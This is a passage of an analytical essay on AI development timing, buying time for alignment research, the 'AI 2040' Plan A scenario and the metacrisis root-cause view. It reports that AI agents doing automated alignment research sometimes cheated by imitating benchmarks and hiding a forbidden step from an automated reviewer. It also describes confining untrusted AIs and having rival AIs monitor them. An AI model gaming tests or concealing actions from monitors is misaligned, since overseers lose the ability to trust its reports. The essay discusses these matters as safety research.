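Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch of superintelligence and more to gain from a successful one, so it makes sense for them to want a launch sooner. Reducing poverty and illness would therefore weaken one source of demand for fast AI. But fixing social problems could also strengthen that demand. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's averages assume everybody gets the longer life, when perhaps only the very rich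 would. People who expect to be left out have little reason to hurry, but they would have more if they came to trust the government to share the benefits.

### Objections to the person-affecting case

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving out most of what people care about. Häggström himself cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI for a chance of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence.

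Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper. Kulveit argued that existing people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years of life omits much of this. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting standard as correct, and that he studied it because it might be part of a more plausible view. He also said that one can analyse the consequences of different launch dates without settling who should choose between them. His reply addresses the charge that the analysis is pointless, but not Häggström's demand for consent.

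Another commenter said that the choice of standard determines the answer in advance, and that earlier generations would have staked humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality if they had reasoned this way. The commenter also argued that governments do care about people not yet born, since they plan for climate change and nuclear waste over decades or centuries. Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, because they spend far more on the present population than on those long-term problems and leave large debts to their successors.

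To test how much the standard matters, one reader re-ran the simplest model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell only from 1,120 to 1,008 years. Halving the death rate would lengthen the wait less than this modest concern for posterity does. Short-term thinking is a cultural problem, so this is perhaps the best argument in the debate for gaining time through cultural change. However, the extra time comes from changing what people value and has little to do with how troubled their world is.

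The 97 percent threshold drew the harshest criticism. A footnote in the paper allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. A commenter pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97 percent of people for certain if the rest could then live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when average life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match.

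Bostrom also conceded a point that helps the case for social repair. He wrote that if people could somehow become "both individually and collectively safe", it would be better, by the person-affecting standard, to develop AI much more slowly and cautiously. He named progress in longevity medicine as one good way to lengthen the optimal timeline for AI.

### Would the world actually wait?

Both models calculate the best date for a single planner who can choose it. Bostrom acknowledges that no such planner exists, and that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. Development might move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively once the pause ended. A pause might also cause a recession and make people more hostile to each other, which would undo some of the social repair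 that had reduced the need to hurry.

One commenter objected that several of these are dangers of a failed pause, and that a successful one would prevent them. That is true, but anyone campaigning for a pause has to consider that it might fail. Better coordination would make failure less likely, by making cheating easier to detect or a military exemption easier to refuse. This benefit is separate from the benefit of lower background risk, and probably more dependable.

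A developer's decision also depends on the risks it faces itself. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance each year that a rival will get there first, and regards that as no better than a disaster. If it followed Binder's rule, with transition risk falling at 10 percent a year as before, it would launch immediately at any transition risk up to about 75 percent. Cutting the background risk of extinction from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would give the world a reason to wait 16 years longer. It would give the company almost no reason to wait, because it would lower the company's 75 percent threshold by less than half a percentage point.

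In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that standard investment theory predicts that investors will delay when a technology is very uncertain. Yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. Tan explains this with a model of pre-emption, in which each side has a reason to move before the other.

For governments, though, the risk of war enters the decision directly. Under Binder's rule, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its country being destroyed in a war, and expected superintelligence to end that danger, would launch once the transition risk fell to 9 percent. If diplomacy reduced that yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the government would wait until the transition risk fell to 1 percent. Better relations between nuclear powers could therefore slow AI even without an agreement about AI. A fall in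 cancer deaths would give the same government much less reason to change its plans, unless its voters had been demanding AI as a cure.

There is limited evidence that AI leaders think about social and medical problems when they argue for speed. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Häggström quotes the last line of a later essay, "We have no time to lose", as a sign that Amodei wants to press ahead, and suspects that glory and ambition motivate him more than money does. But the line follows a passage about humanity finding the strength to survive a dangerous period, so it could just as well express urgency about the risks. A few essays by one executive also cannot show how common humanitarian reasons are among AI leaders. Even counting these reasons in all their speeches would probably overstate the reasons' influence, since curing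 disease is a more attractive motive to give in public than gaining market share.

Leaders' responses to changing circumstances are better evidence. Disease was no less of a problem when Amodei called for an extra year or two, and President Trump's reason for refusing to slow down was China. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also noted that societies give radical life extension almost no priority, which would be strange if a widespread wish for longer life were driving the race to build AI.

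## How much does extra time help alignment research?

Binder and Bostrom assume in their models that transition risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, such as 10 percent. Whether the risk would actually fall this way depends on what alignment researchers could do with the extra years.

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Akash, Thomas Larsen and Olivia Jimenez thought that buying time could help a great deal, because anyone who delays AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work. They estimated that about 80 percent of alignment researchers were working directly on the technical problem, and they wanted to cut this to 50 percent and have the other half buy time.

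Their sequel, *Ways to buy time*, suggests that these people could talk to researchers at leading AI companies, demonstrate alignment failures in existing models, look for flaws in the safety methods that companies rely on, or hold events where the people building AGI meet the people worried about it. It assumes that the date of AGI depends largely on how concerned these companies' leaders and researchers are, and on how easily they can act on that concern. These efforts would address cultural problems within a few companies rather than across a whole society.

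### How long the delay has to be

A commenter on Akash's post turned the argument into an inequality. Suppose the average alignment researcher does x units of work a year, p researchers are at work, and n years remain before AGI. Somebody who keeps doing research contributes x × n. Somebody who spends those years delaying AGI by m years contributes x × m × p, because everyone works for longer. Buying time is therefore the better choice when

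m × p > n.

If there are 300 equally productive alignment researchers, one who spends a year on buying time must delay AGI by 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days, to break even.

The figure of 300 comes from Linch, another commenter, who compared it with perhaps 30,000 people working on AI capabilities. Linch reasoned that with 100 times as many people working in the opposite direction, buying time should be about 100 times less efficient than alignment research. Someone replied that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out because it lowers the chance of success for both kinds of work.

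The reply is right that an extra day gives 300 researchers a day's work each, however many people are building AI. But the number of people building AI still affects how hard it is to produce the delay. If all 30,000 contribute equally, slowing them by 1/300 of a year means removing about 100 researcher-years from their work, which is Linch's ratio again. An advocate who wins people over one at a time would have to persuade 100 of them to stop for a year.

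An advocate who influences a company's policy or a law could buy time much faster. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

Linch's head counts were rough even in 2022. Another commenter thought only about 30 people were at the frontier of alignment and 3,000 at the frontier of capabilities, which gives the same ratio but a different break-even delay. The alignment field has grown since, partly through staff transfers like Anthropic's. AI agents also do some of the research now, so a count of people understates the amount of work done.

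| Equally productive alignment researchers | Delay needed to justify one person-year |
|---|---|
| 30 | 12 days |
| 300 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 9 hours |
| 3,000 | 3 hours |

As the field grows, a delay becomes more valuable, while each additional researcher probably adds less because others will already have taken the easiest problems.

### Where the inequality misleads

The more productive a researcher is, the longer they would have to delay AGI to justify leaving research. In a field of 300 people, someone who does ten times as much useful work as the average member would have to delay it by 12 days a year. That person may also be bad at persuasion. One commenter suspected that the best alignment researchers share only some traits with people who have a lot of social influence, and concluded that most of the best researchers should keep doing research.

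Trying to buy time might also bring AGI closer. *Ways to buy time* warns that many of its suggestions carry serious risks. An event for capabilities and alignment researchers could give the capabilities researchers new ideas, and alignment researchers could lose respect through clumsy outreach. One reader thought that about half of the suggestions do harm when done badly, and that people were probably doing them badly. The reader thought the other half were great, but that safety and governance teams inside AI companies were already doing them and were better placed to.

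Research and buying time also overlap more than the inequality implies. For example, demonstrating that a current model deceives its users is technical work that may help researchers fix the problem and persuade a company to hold the model back. One commenter estimated that close to half of the alignment community was already buying time in this broad sense.

Some research has to happen in sequence, which matters more to the case for social repair. Suppose a safety method needs five rounds of experiments, and each takes a year because its results determine the design of the next. If AGI is four years away, hiring another thousand people won't make time for the fifth round, but a one-year delay will. The simple model W = r × T misses this because it assumes a higher r can always make up for a shorter T.

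A comment on *a note about differential technological development* gives interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, as a possible example. Researchers may first have to learn how to interpret the type of model in use before many people can apply the method in parallel. More capable models can be easier to interpret, though, so the commenter wanted to know at which level of capability researchers learn the most for the time used up in reaching it.

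The value of an extra year depends on which AI systems researchers have to study. One commenter guessed that a year with quite advanced AI might be worth ten years with the models available at the time. Another argued that stopping semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have produced almost no extra alignment progress, because nobody then had anything like the relevant systems. If a late year is worth ten early ones, then for a field of 300 researchers, a delay of about three hours once AI is advanced would be worth as much as one person-year of research now. Bostrom prefers to pause after AGI becomes possible for the same reason. The counterargument is that it takes years to discard bad theories and find better ones, so an early start still helps.

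### The overhang objection

An early delay might also leave less time later, because AI could advance explosively once a pause ended, a danger Bostrom mentions. The unused potential that builds up during the pause is called an "overhang".

A small calculation can show when this would cancel out the benefit. Suppose a pause adds one year now, and faster progress then removes a fraction c of a year near the end, when each year is worth k times as much to alignment research. The net gain, measured in years of present research, is

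1 − c × k.

If late years are worth twice as much as early ones, an early pause does harm once faster progress afterwards cancels more than half of the delay. If they are worth ten times as much, cancelling more than a tenth is enough. People who value late time very highly should therefore be wary of early pauses, unless the pauses also restrict the chips and research that would let developers catch up.

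Grace gives several versions of this objection. Faster progress now might be smoother, which would make it harder for one developer to get far ahead and easier for everyone to see what is coming. Developers who can delay only for a limited time might do better to save the delay for later. And if the money available for hardware grows at its own pace, faster progress now might force slower progress later, leaving more time with AI that is informative but not yet catastrophic. Grace thinks each version could plausibly be right or wrong, and knows of no decisive analysis of any of them.

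Most of this debate is several years old, and the case for saving delays for later has since weakened. In 2022, *Ways to buy time* assumed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. If an automated coder arrives between 2027 and 2030, as the AI Futures Project's median forecasts suggest, researchers are already working with fairly informative systems, and k is probably much closer to 1 than to 10.

Grace also gives reasons for delay beyond allowing more research. Relations between countries change often, so each extra year is another chance for an agreement that was previously impossible. Public opinion can shift even faster, as it did in February 2020, when many people changed their minds about the coronavirus. A one-year delay might therefore give the public time to demand several more years, so on this view social repair and delay can help each other.

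Grace also doubts that a year or two is the longest possible delay. As an example of a much longer one, she says American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She adds that regulators don't need to understand a technology to slow it down. However, a strep A vaccine didn't promise any country an advantage over a rival, and a poorly targeted rule could slow safety research as much as capabilities research.

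### A transition lasting a decade

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for a much longer delay. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Larsen, who joined the project after co-writing the 2022 post, describes the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as a transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

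In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and have it work on alignment.

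Because nobody could be sure that these AIs were aligned, they would work inside guarded data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that copying one out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Researchers would first use the confined AIs to find ways of making AI more trustworthy, then give them harder alignment problems as trust grew. Alexander expects the confined AIs to eventually do tens of billions of researcher-years of work.

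If so many AI researchers can do honest work in parallel, one human's technical work would add almost nothing to the total, while an extra month would add an enormous amount. But if people have to check each step before the next can begin, a billion AI researchers may finish little sooner than a million.

The timetable is also a little unclear. Alexander mentions about ten years of alignment work at the top-human level, but the scenario has governments trusting AIs with ultimate control of their weapons around 2040, only about five years after the mid-2030s. He says superintelligence could wait until 2100 if the AIs needed that long.

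The plan's designers don't want an indefinite delay, partly because waiting would harm people alive today and partly because an agreement to delay might not hold. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but broke down over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms might eventually allow a university laboratory to train a dangerous system, which would make cheating almost impossible to detect. Extra time is therefore worth most in the first decade or two, before the agreement protecting it becomes less reliable.

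The plan requires strikingly little trust, which matters for the argument about social repair. Its inspections should make the agreement worth keeping even for a government that expects the other side to cheat. Two hostile countries could in theory gain a decade without first repairing their relationship, but their leaders would still have to want it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader thought politicians were more likely to take over the AI companies, because that would be simpler and more popular.

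### What automated researchers can do with a month

Plan A relies on AI doing most of the alignment research, and there is now some evidence that AI can do part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

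Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see and build on each other's attempts.

Chen and colleagues scored each training method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, to check that a method had changed the model's behaviour and not just taught it to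 pass particular tests.

The leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

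Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply promising methods in greater numbers than people can, and that people can then refine these methods.

The agents were still much cheaper than the researchers, at about $4 an hour to run compared with $150 an hour in pay. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting graphics processors, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. A laboratory could complete about 15 such runs in a month one after another, or many more in parallel. For problems of this kind, a month of delay would allow far more research in 2026 than in 2022.

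But these are the easiest alignment problems to automate, because they already have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast them with tasks such as supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, where people may not notice a mistake. Even on the easier problems, monitors detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. An agent that cheated on a problem without a reliable test might waste the extra month or convince a company that an unsafe system was safe.

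Automation also shifts the bottleneck to human judgement. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight spent running experiments and two spent deciding whether those experiments measure the right thing. If AI runs the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 months, and human judgement accounts for about 70 percent of that time. An extra month then adds roughly as much progress as people can check in a month, however many AI agents are available.

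The same agents can also speed up capabilities research. If they double the rate of safety work but halve the time left before dangerous AI, the total amount of safety work, W = r × T, stays the same. The agents help safety only if they speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule for capabilities research could help if safety researchers use each new model during the wait. For 300 people, 14 days is about 11.5 person-years of work, before counting any agents.

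### More research without a delay

Better institutions could also raise r directly by moving people and money into safety work. By Linch's figures, moving 300 of the 30,000 capabilities researchers to alignment would double the rate of alignment research if they were as productive as the people already there. If AGI is four years away, that would add as much alignment research as another four years at the old rate. The capabilities field would lose only 1 percent of its workforce, which would delay AGI by about two weeks. If the newcomers were half as productive, they would still add two years' worth of research.

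One critic of Akash's post expected expanding the alignment field to be easier than buying time, because the field was small enough to double, whereas a delay required many people to stop doing something they had strong incentives to do. Expanding the field helps less when work has to happen in sequence, because newcomers can't start the fifth round of experiments before somebody has finished the fourth. Newcomers who join safety teams at AI companies may also make the companies' products more capable, a risk that *Ways to buy time* acknowledges.

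Funders can now buy safety research more directly than they could in 2022, because they can pay for AI agents and computing power without waiting for universities to train more people. In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety reduces the risk even without a slowdown. A government could require companies to do this, or a public research agency could pay for it.

An agency could also fund benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve a model on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the agents need several good benchmarks for each failure. A company has little reason to build and check these for its competitors.

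Better relations between companies would help them share what they learn. In one of Grace's models, two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of each one's safety work also benefits the other. Grace finds that if one developer puts everything into capabilities, then under some assumptions the other should put everything into safety. This leaves the second developer no chance of finishing first, but it makes the eventual winner half as safe as it could be. She describes the models as flawed in many ways. But if companies shared all their safety results, the same research would protect the winner twice as well, without anybody slowing down.

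## Are coordination and culture really the cause of AI risk?

Some advocates of fixing coordination and culture want to do more than give alignment researchers extra time. They see dangerous AI as a symptom of a society that competes too hard and reasons too poorly, so they expect that if the world solved alignment and changed nothing else, another threat would soon follow. The best-known version of this view comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Civilization Research Institute, who popularised the word "metacrisis" for the common source of humanity's largest risks.

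### The root-cause view

In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, Schmachtenberger traces all human-made catastrophic risks to two "generator functions", processes that keep producing new dangers. One is win-lose competition between people whose technology keeps multiplying their power. The other is the replacement of natural systems, which repair themselves, with built systems that can't and that become more fragile as they become more connected. Competition is clearly relevant to AI, but fragility explains ecological collapse better than it explains why a company would release a misaligned system.

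In conversation with the podcaster Jim Rutt, Schmachtenberger uses lions and gazelles to illustrate the danger of competition (Rutt and Schmachtenberger, in *Transcript of Episode 7*). Both species evolve slowly and in response to each other, so neither gets far ahead. If lions suddenly became a thousand times faster, they would eat all the gazelles and then die out. People can improve their tools much faster than their environment can adapt, and their rivals copy each improvement, so everyone's power to do damage keeps growing. Schmachtenberger concludes that preventing one AGI disaster would not buy much time, because the same process would soon produce another catastrophe.

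Euan McLean, a former particle physicist who has worked in AI safety, applied this idea to AI in "The root cause", a fictional dialogue he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. Diego, an alignment researcher, asks his manager, Amina, what would cause an AI catastrophe. She answers that a company would release a misaligned AGI because it was racing other companies, and that they would all be racing because any company that stopped alone would lose out. Amina thinks the explanation ends there, with game theory and human nature.

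Diego thinks the cause goes further back. He says racing continues partly because people believe that rivalry is natural and that somebody always has to lose, and that companies want AGI so badly because their culture treats better technology and greater wealth as good in themselves. Silicon Valley and the US government seldom question this, because they trust markets to choose the right inventions. Diego calls this set of assumptions "modernity". He credits it with doubling life expectancy and halving child mortality, but thinks it is too immature to manage the power it has created. An alignment technique or a new law might prevent one disaster, but he expects dangerous inventions to keep coming until one causes a disaster that humanity fails to prevent.

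The worry that humanity has more power than wisdom is also common within the AI industry. *A Country of Geniuses* (Hagens, 2026) attributes it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described a "technological adolescence" in which a species can destroy its world before it has learned restraint. Hagens notes that Amodei raised the same concern in an essay.

### Would another danger replace AI?

How much time a single fix buys depends on how the total risk is divided among its sources. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year and comes equally from five sources. The average wait for a catastrophe is then 100 years, and eliminating one source lengthens it to 125. If AI instead accounts for 80 percent of the risk, eliminating that share lengthens the wait to 500 years. Schmachtenberger's claim that a single fix buys little time therefore holds only if AI is a fairly small part of the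 problem.

Yet he also gives reasons to think it is a large part. *What Might Have Been* quotes him as calling AI an accelerant of every risk in the metacrisis, and AI's effect on other dangers is a main subject of *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023). If he is right, AI deserves special attention, though alignment would remove only some of the danger, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants can still help the user design a weapon.

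New risks keep appearing, but that also doesn't make catastrophe inevitable. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year would eventually destroy any civilization, but humanity would have an even chance of surviving for almost 700 years. If the risk started at 0.5 percent a year and halved every century, humanity would have about a 49 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Anyone who holds the root-cause view needs a reason to believe that ordinary safety improvements can't reduce the risk this quickly.

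History provides only weak support for such a reason. Diego points out that the Babylonians, Romans, Mongols and Ottomans all fell, and says a global civilization that fell the same way could take everybody with it. One commenter replied that these were states or dynasties, that outsiders overthrew some of them, and that other states took their place. Their collapse is little evidence of whether humanity will destroy itself.

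Schmachtenberger allows that enormous investment might slow the risks one at a time, although he considers disaster inevitable as long as the generator functions remain (Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*). Buying time for alignment only requires slowing one of those risks, so his theory doesn't rule out targeted work on AI. It does imply that humanity would still have to address the generator functions afterward to avoid disaster.

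### Weak links in the argument

A critic of the dialogue accepted that technology has made people more powerful and more capable of destroying themselves, but rejected the premise that culture is too immature to cope. The critic pointed out that the dialogue uses "culture" to include society's assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of the world, and that some of these must matter more than others. A society's values probably affect how it uses AI much more than its symbols do.

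In a separate discussion, McLean accepts that it is fair to call such ideas indirect, but he says a problem can be real even if it is hard to state. He reports that metacrisis thinkers compare effective altruists to someone who looks for lost keys only under the lamppost because the light is there, though he doesn't fully endorse the comparison.

He has a point, but anybody repairing a culture still has to choose which part to work on, and the theorists disagree about that. According to *Metacrisis*, a survey of their ideas, the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame liberal individualism, the education theorist Zak Stein blames the way each generation passes its culture to the next, and Nate Hagens emphasises an economy built on a temporary supply of fossil fuels. Outside this group, *There are a thousand hacking at the branches of evil to one* notes that people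 who look for one cause behind all the world's problems also propose metascience, the study of how to do science better. A religious revival, a new school curriculum and better research funding would have very different effects on AI companies.

The theories also differ on when the problem began. Diego blames assumptions that spread after the Enlightenment, but *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* reports that Schmachtenberger finds the same destructive patterns in the wars and ecological collapses of much older societies, including the Maya and Easter Island. If those societies competed just as destructively, modern beliefs can't be the original source of rivalry, though they could still explain why people now have such powerful technology to compete with.

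Diego's claim that beliefs sustain racing is true only in some situations. In the original payoff table, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so changing its beliefs about human nature would make no difference. The critic similarly argued that game theory describes pressures that exist however cooperative most people are. McLean replied that metacrisis thinkers would ask how confident anyone should be that rivalry always arises. Their doubt is most reasonable where the danger is high enough for distrust alone to cause a race.

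Another commenter on the dialogue was sceptical because a single cure for every risk needs many things to be true at once. The risks must share a cause, people must identify it correctly, somebody must be able to change it, the change must reduce each risk, and it must come soon enough. If each of these has a 70 percent chance, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 17 percent.

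The calculation understates the case for the root-cause view, because a partial repair could still do some good. Alignment research also depends on several things going right. Diego notes that a successful technique must reach the first AGI developer, then its competitors, and then whoever builds AGI after them. The technique must also work, which makes four conditions, and at 70 percent each, the chance that all of them hold is 24 percent. A better reason to doubt the root-cause view is that nobody has shown that repairing a culture lowers AI risk, whereas alignment researchers can test their technique on a real model. A critic on the Forum page *what is integral altruism*, which is about McLean's attempt to combine effective altruism with ideas like these, complained that whole-system thinkers keep widening their view without committing to an option that might fail.

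### Have rivals cooperated without a new culture?

The dialogue's critic also thought countries often cooperate when it matters most, citing nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer). On this view, people already know which institutions they need and should strengthen them.

CFCs are probably the best example. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, during the Cold War, and later phased out nearly all production. They used trade restrictions, deadlines and money for poorer countries, and nobody had to stop believing that people are naturally competitive.

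The case also counts against Schmachtenberger's reply to Rutt. Playing the sceptic, Rutt suggested that democracies could reduce the influence of money on politics and charge companies for the damage they do. Schmachtenberger said this couldn't work even in principle because, he argued, the economic interests a law is meant to restrain end up shaping it. But chemical manufacturers were also wealthy and had lobbyists, and governments still regulated them successfully.

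However, AI is a harder case. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, while a company that gives up the most capable AI has no equivalent product to sell. A country that stopped making CFCs also didn't expose itself to attack. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in this respect, and cooperation has slowed their spread without preventing it. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Rivals have agreed on some dangers without a cultural transformation, but that doesn't mean they will agree on AI.

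### Testing the cause with two questions

If rivalry were the root cause of AI risk, removing it should remove the risk. We can test this by imagining four worlds that differ in whether AI developers are rivals and how well they understand the danger, and asking whether anyone in each world would build unsafe AI.

| | Good understanding | Poor understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalry** | Sometimes | Very likely |
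| **No rivalry** | Unlikely, unless those in charge accept the risk | Quite possibly, by mistake |

In the world with rivalry and poor understanding, developers have a reason to hurry and see little reason to slow down. Both supporters and critics of the root-cause view would expect trouble in this world.

When rivals understand the danger well, the result depends on their incentives. *Metacrisis* gives the example of an AI company that adopts a culture of wisdom and careful safety work, then loses its market to a company that cares only about fast innovation. Similarly, in Gan's model, a company gains by breaking a pledge to slow down even when its rivals keep theirs. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals who know that the danger is high may hold back. Understanding can be enough to prevent disaster if it makes winning the race less attractive than stopping together.

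The root-cause view is hardest to defend in a world with no rivalry but poor understanding of AI. Even if every country joined a single AI project, shared its results and trusted the others completely, the project's researchers could misread their test results and release a system that behaved well only while people were watching. This could happen without anyone cutting corners to beat a rival, because the tests would be bad at detecting such a system.

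Binder's model, which has a single planner and therefore no race, illustrates how much such a mistake could reduce the chance of success. In the earlier example with a background risk of 0.1 percent, the planner waited 30 years and had a 96 percent chance of success. If the planner instead underestimates the transition risk by a factor of ten, it launches after about seven years, believing the risk is 1 percent when it is actually 10 percent. Its chance of success drops to 89 percent. A planner that judged the transition risk correctly would have the same chance with five times the background risk.

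Even without rivalry, someone who understood the risks well might knowingly launch a dangerous system. People who accepted Bostrom's example of launching after eight months, with the risk still at about 19 percent, could cooperate perfectly and take a gamble that others would find appalling.

So rivalry can make unsafe AI much more likely without being necessary for it. A defender of the root-cause view might answer that poor understanding is a cultural problem too. This is partly right, because a society that dismisses warnings for political reasons will understand AI less well than it could.

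But understanding also requires knowledge that good public reasoning can't supply by itself. Companies sold CFCs for about four decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these compounds could destroy ozone. More trust or wiser voters would not have revealed the danger without the chemistry. For AI, alignment research has to supply much of the equivalent knowledge, including how to tell whether a system is trustworthy. A wiser society might insist on having that knowledge before proceeding, but researchers would still have to produce it.

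Fixing coordination in the wrong way might create another problem. According to *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, Schmachtenberger wants to avoid both uncoordinated competition that ends in catastrophe and authoritarian control that prevents competition. An authoritarian government could end the race between its own companies but understand the danger less well than they did, because officials would be afraid to report bad news. Schmachtenberger hopes for a "third attractor", a stable society that coordinates without concentrating power and makes better decisions collectively.

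### Would a healthier society build AI faster?

Social repair could also bring dangerous AI closer. Schmachtenberger describes earlier advances in civilization, including the Enlightenment and the founding of America, as making people better at winning contests against outsiders. A country that repaired its politics and rebuilt public trust might use its new strength to organise a faster national AI programme. He therefore wants all of humanity to cooperate, with no outsiders left to compete against, which is far harder than governing one country better.

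Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, raised a related worry in a 2013 LessWrong post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He suspected that slower growth does improve the chance of "friendly AI" (FAI), an older term for aligned AI. Growth funds more safety research and more AI research in general, but he thought the work of building unsafe AI was easier to divide among many people, while aligned AI depended more on insights that have to come one after another.

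If safety research goes h times as fast and dangerous AI arrives g times as fast, the total safety work done before the deadline, W, becomes

W × h / g.

If a healthier society speeds up both safety and capabilities research by 25 percent, the total amount of safety research stays the same, but researchers have to do four years of work in 3.2 years. If safety research speeds up by 10 percent and capabilities research by 25 percent, the total falls by 12 percent.

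Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was both less worried and less hopeful about growth. In *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), he argued that economic and technological progress can't continue near its present rate forever, so faster progress mostly brings humanity to the same destination sooner. Progress is still valuable to people alive today, but someone who accepts this argument needs a more specific reason to think that a healthier society would make the arrival of AI safer.

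Yudkowsky's distinction between the two kinds of research seems less clear now that AI agents can work in parallel on well-defined alignment failures, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. His concern still applies to safety work that people have to do in sequence or check themselves.

The most useful kinds of social repair are therefore those that raise h more than g, or lower g.

| Improvement | Likely effect on capabilities | Likely effect on safety | Favours |
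|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for power stations and data centres | Large increase | Some increase, through cheaper computing | Capabilities |
| Better technical education | More researchers | More researchers | Neither, or capabilities |
| More trust within one country | Easier to organise a national project | Easier to regulate companies | Unclear |
| Inspections that rival countries accept | Less reason to race | More time for research and testing | Safety |
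| Protection for employees who report dangers | Little change, or some delay | Earlier warnings | Safety |
| Public funding for alignment benchmarks | Small increase | Faster research | Safety |

These are judgements, and the details could change them. For example, an inspection scheme that leaked technical secrets would advance AI capabilities, and a technical degree with good safety courses might help alignment more than most technical degrees do. But the repairs that most clearly favour safety are narrow. General improvements in education, trust or economic efficiency may be valuable for other reasons and still leave alignment researchers no better prepared when dangerous AI arrives.

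### Is an earlier cause a better place to act?

Even if Diego's explanation is correct all the way back to modern culture, it doesn't follow that people should work on culture first. The Effective Altruism Forum post *against addressing root causes* points out that the ultimate cause of smallpox was the way evolution produces dangerous viruses, but health workers eradicated the disease without changing evolution. The post also defends treating a gunshot victim before reducing the number of guns, and says that talk of root causes often becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

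Commenters replied with cases in which addressing an earlier cause is plainly better. During a cholera outbreak, paying for doctors helps today's patients, but replacing the contaminated well prevents new cases. Abolishing slavery achieved what helping enslaved people one at a time could not. Several commenters added that people can often do both.

The well and the virus differ in how easily people can change them and in how much of the harm depends on them. An effect also tends to shrink as it passes along a chain of causes, so acting closer to the root isn't automatically better. Suppose a programme reduces distrust between AI developers by 10 percent, distrust causes 30 percent of racing, and racing causes half of AI risk. If each effect is proportional, the programme reduces AI risk by 1.5 percent. It might still be worthwhile if it was cheap or also reduced the risk of war.

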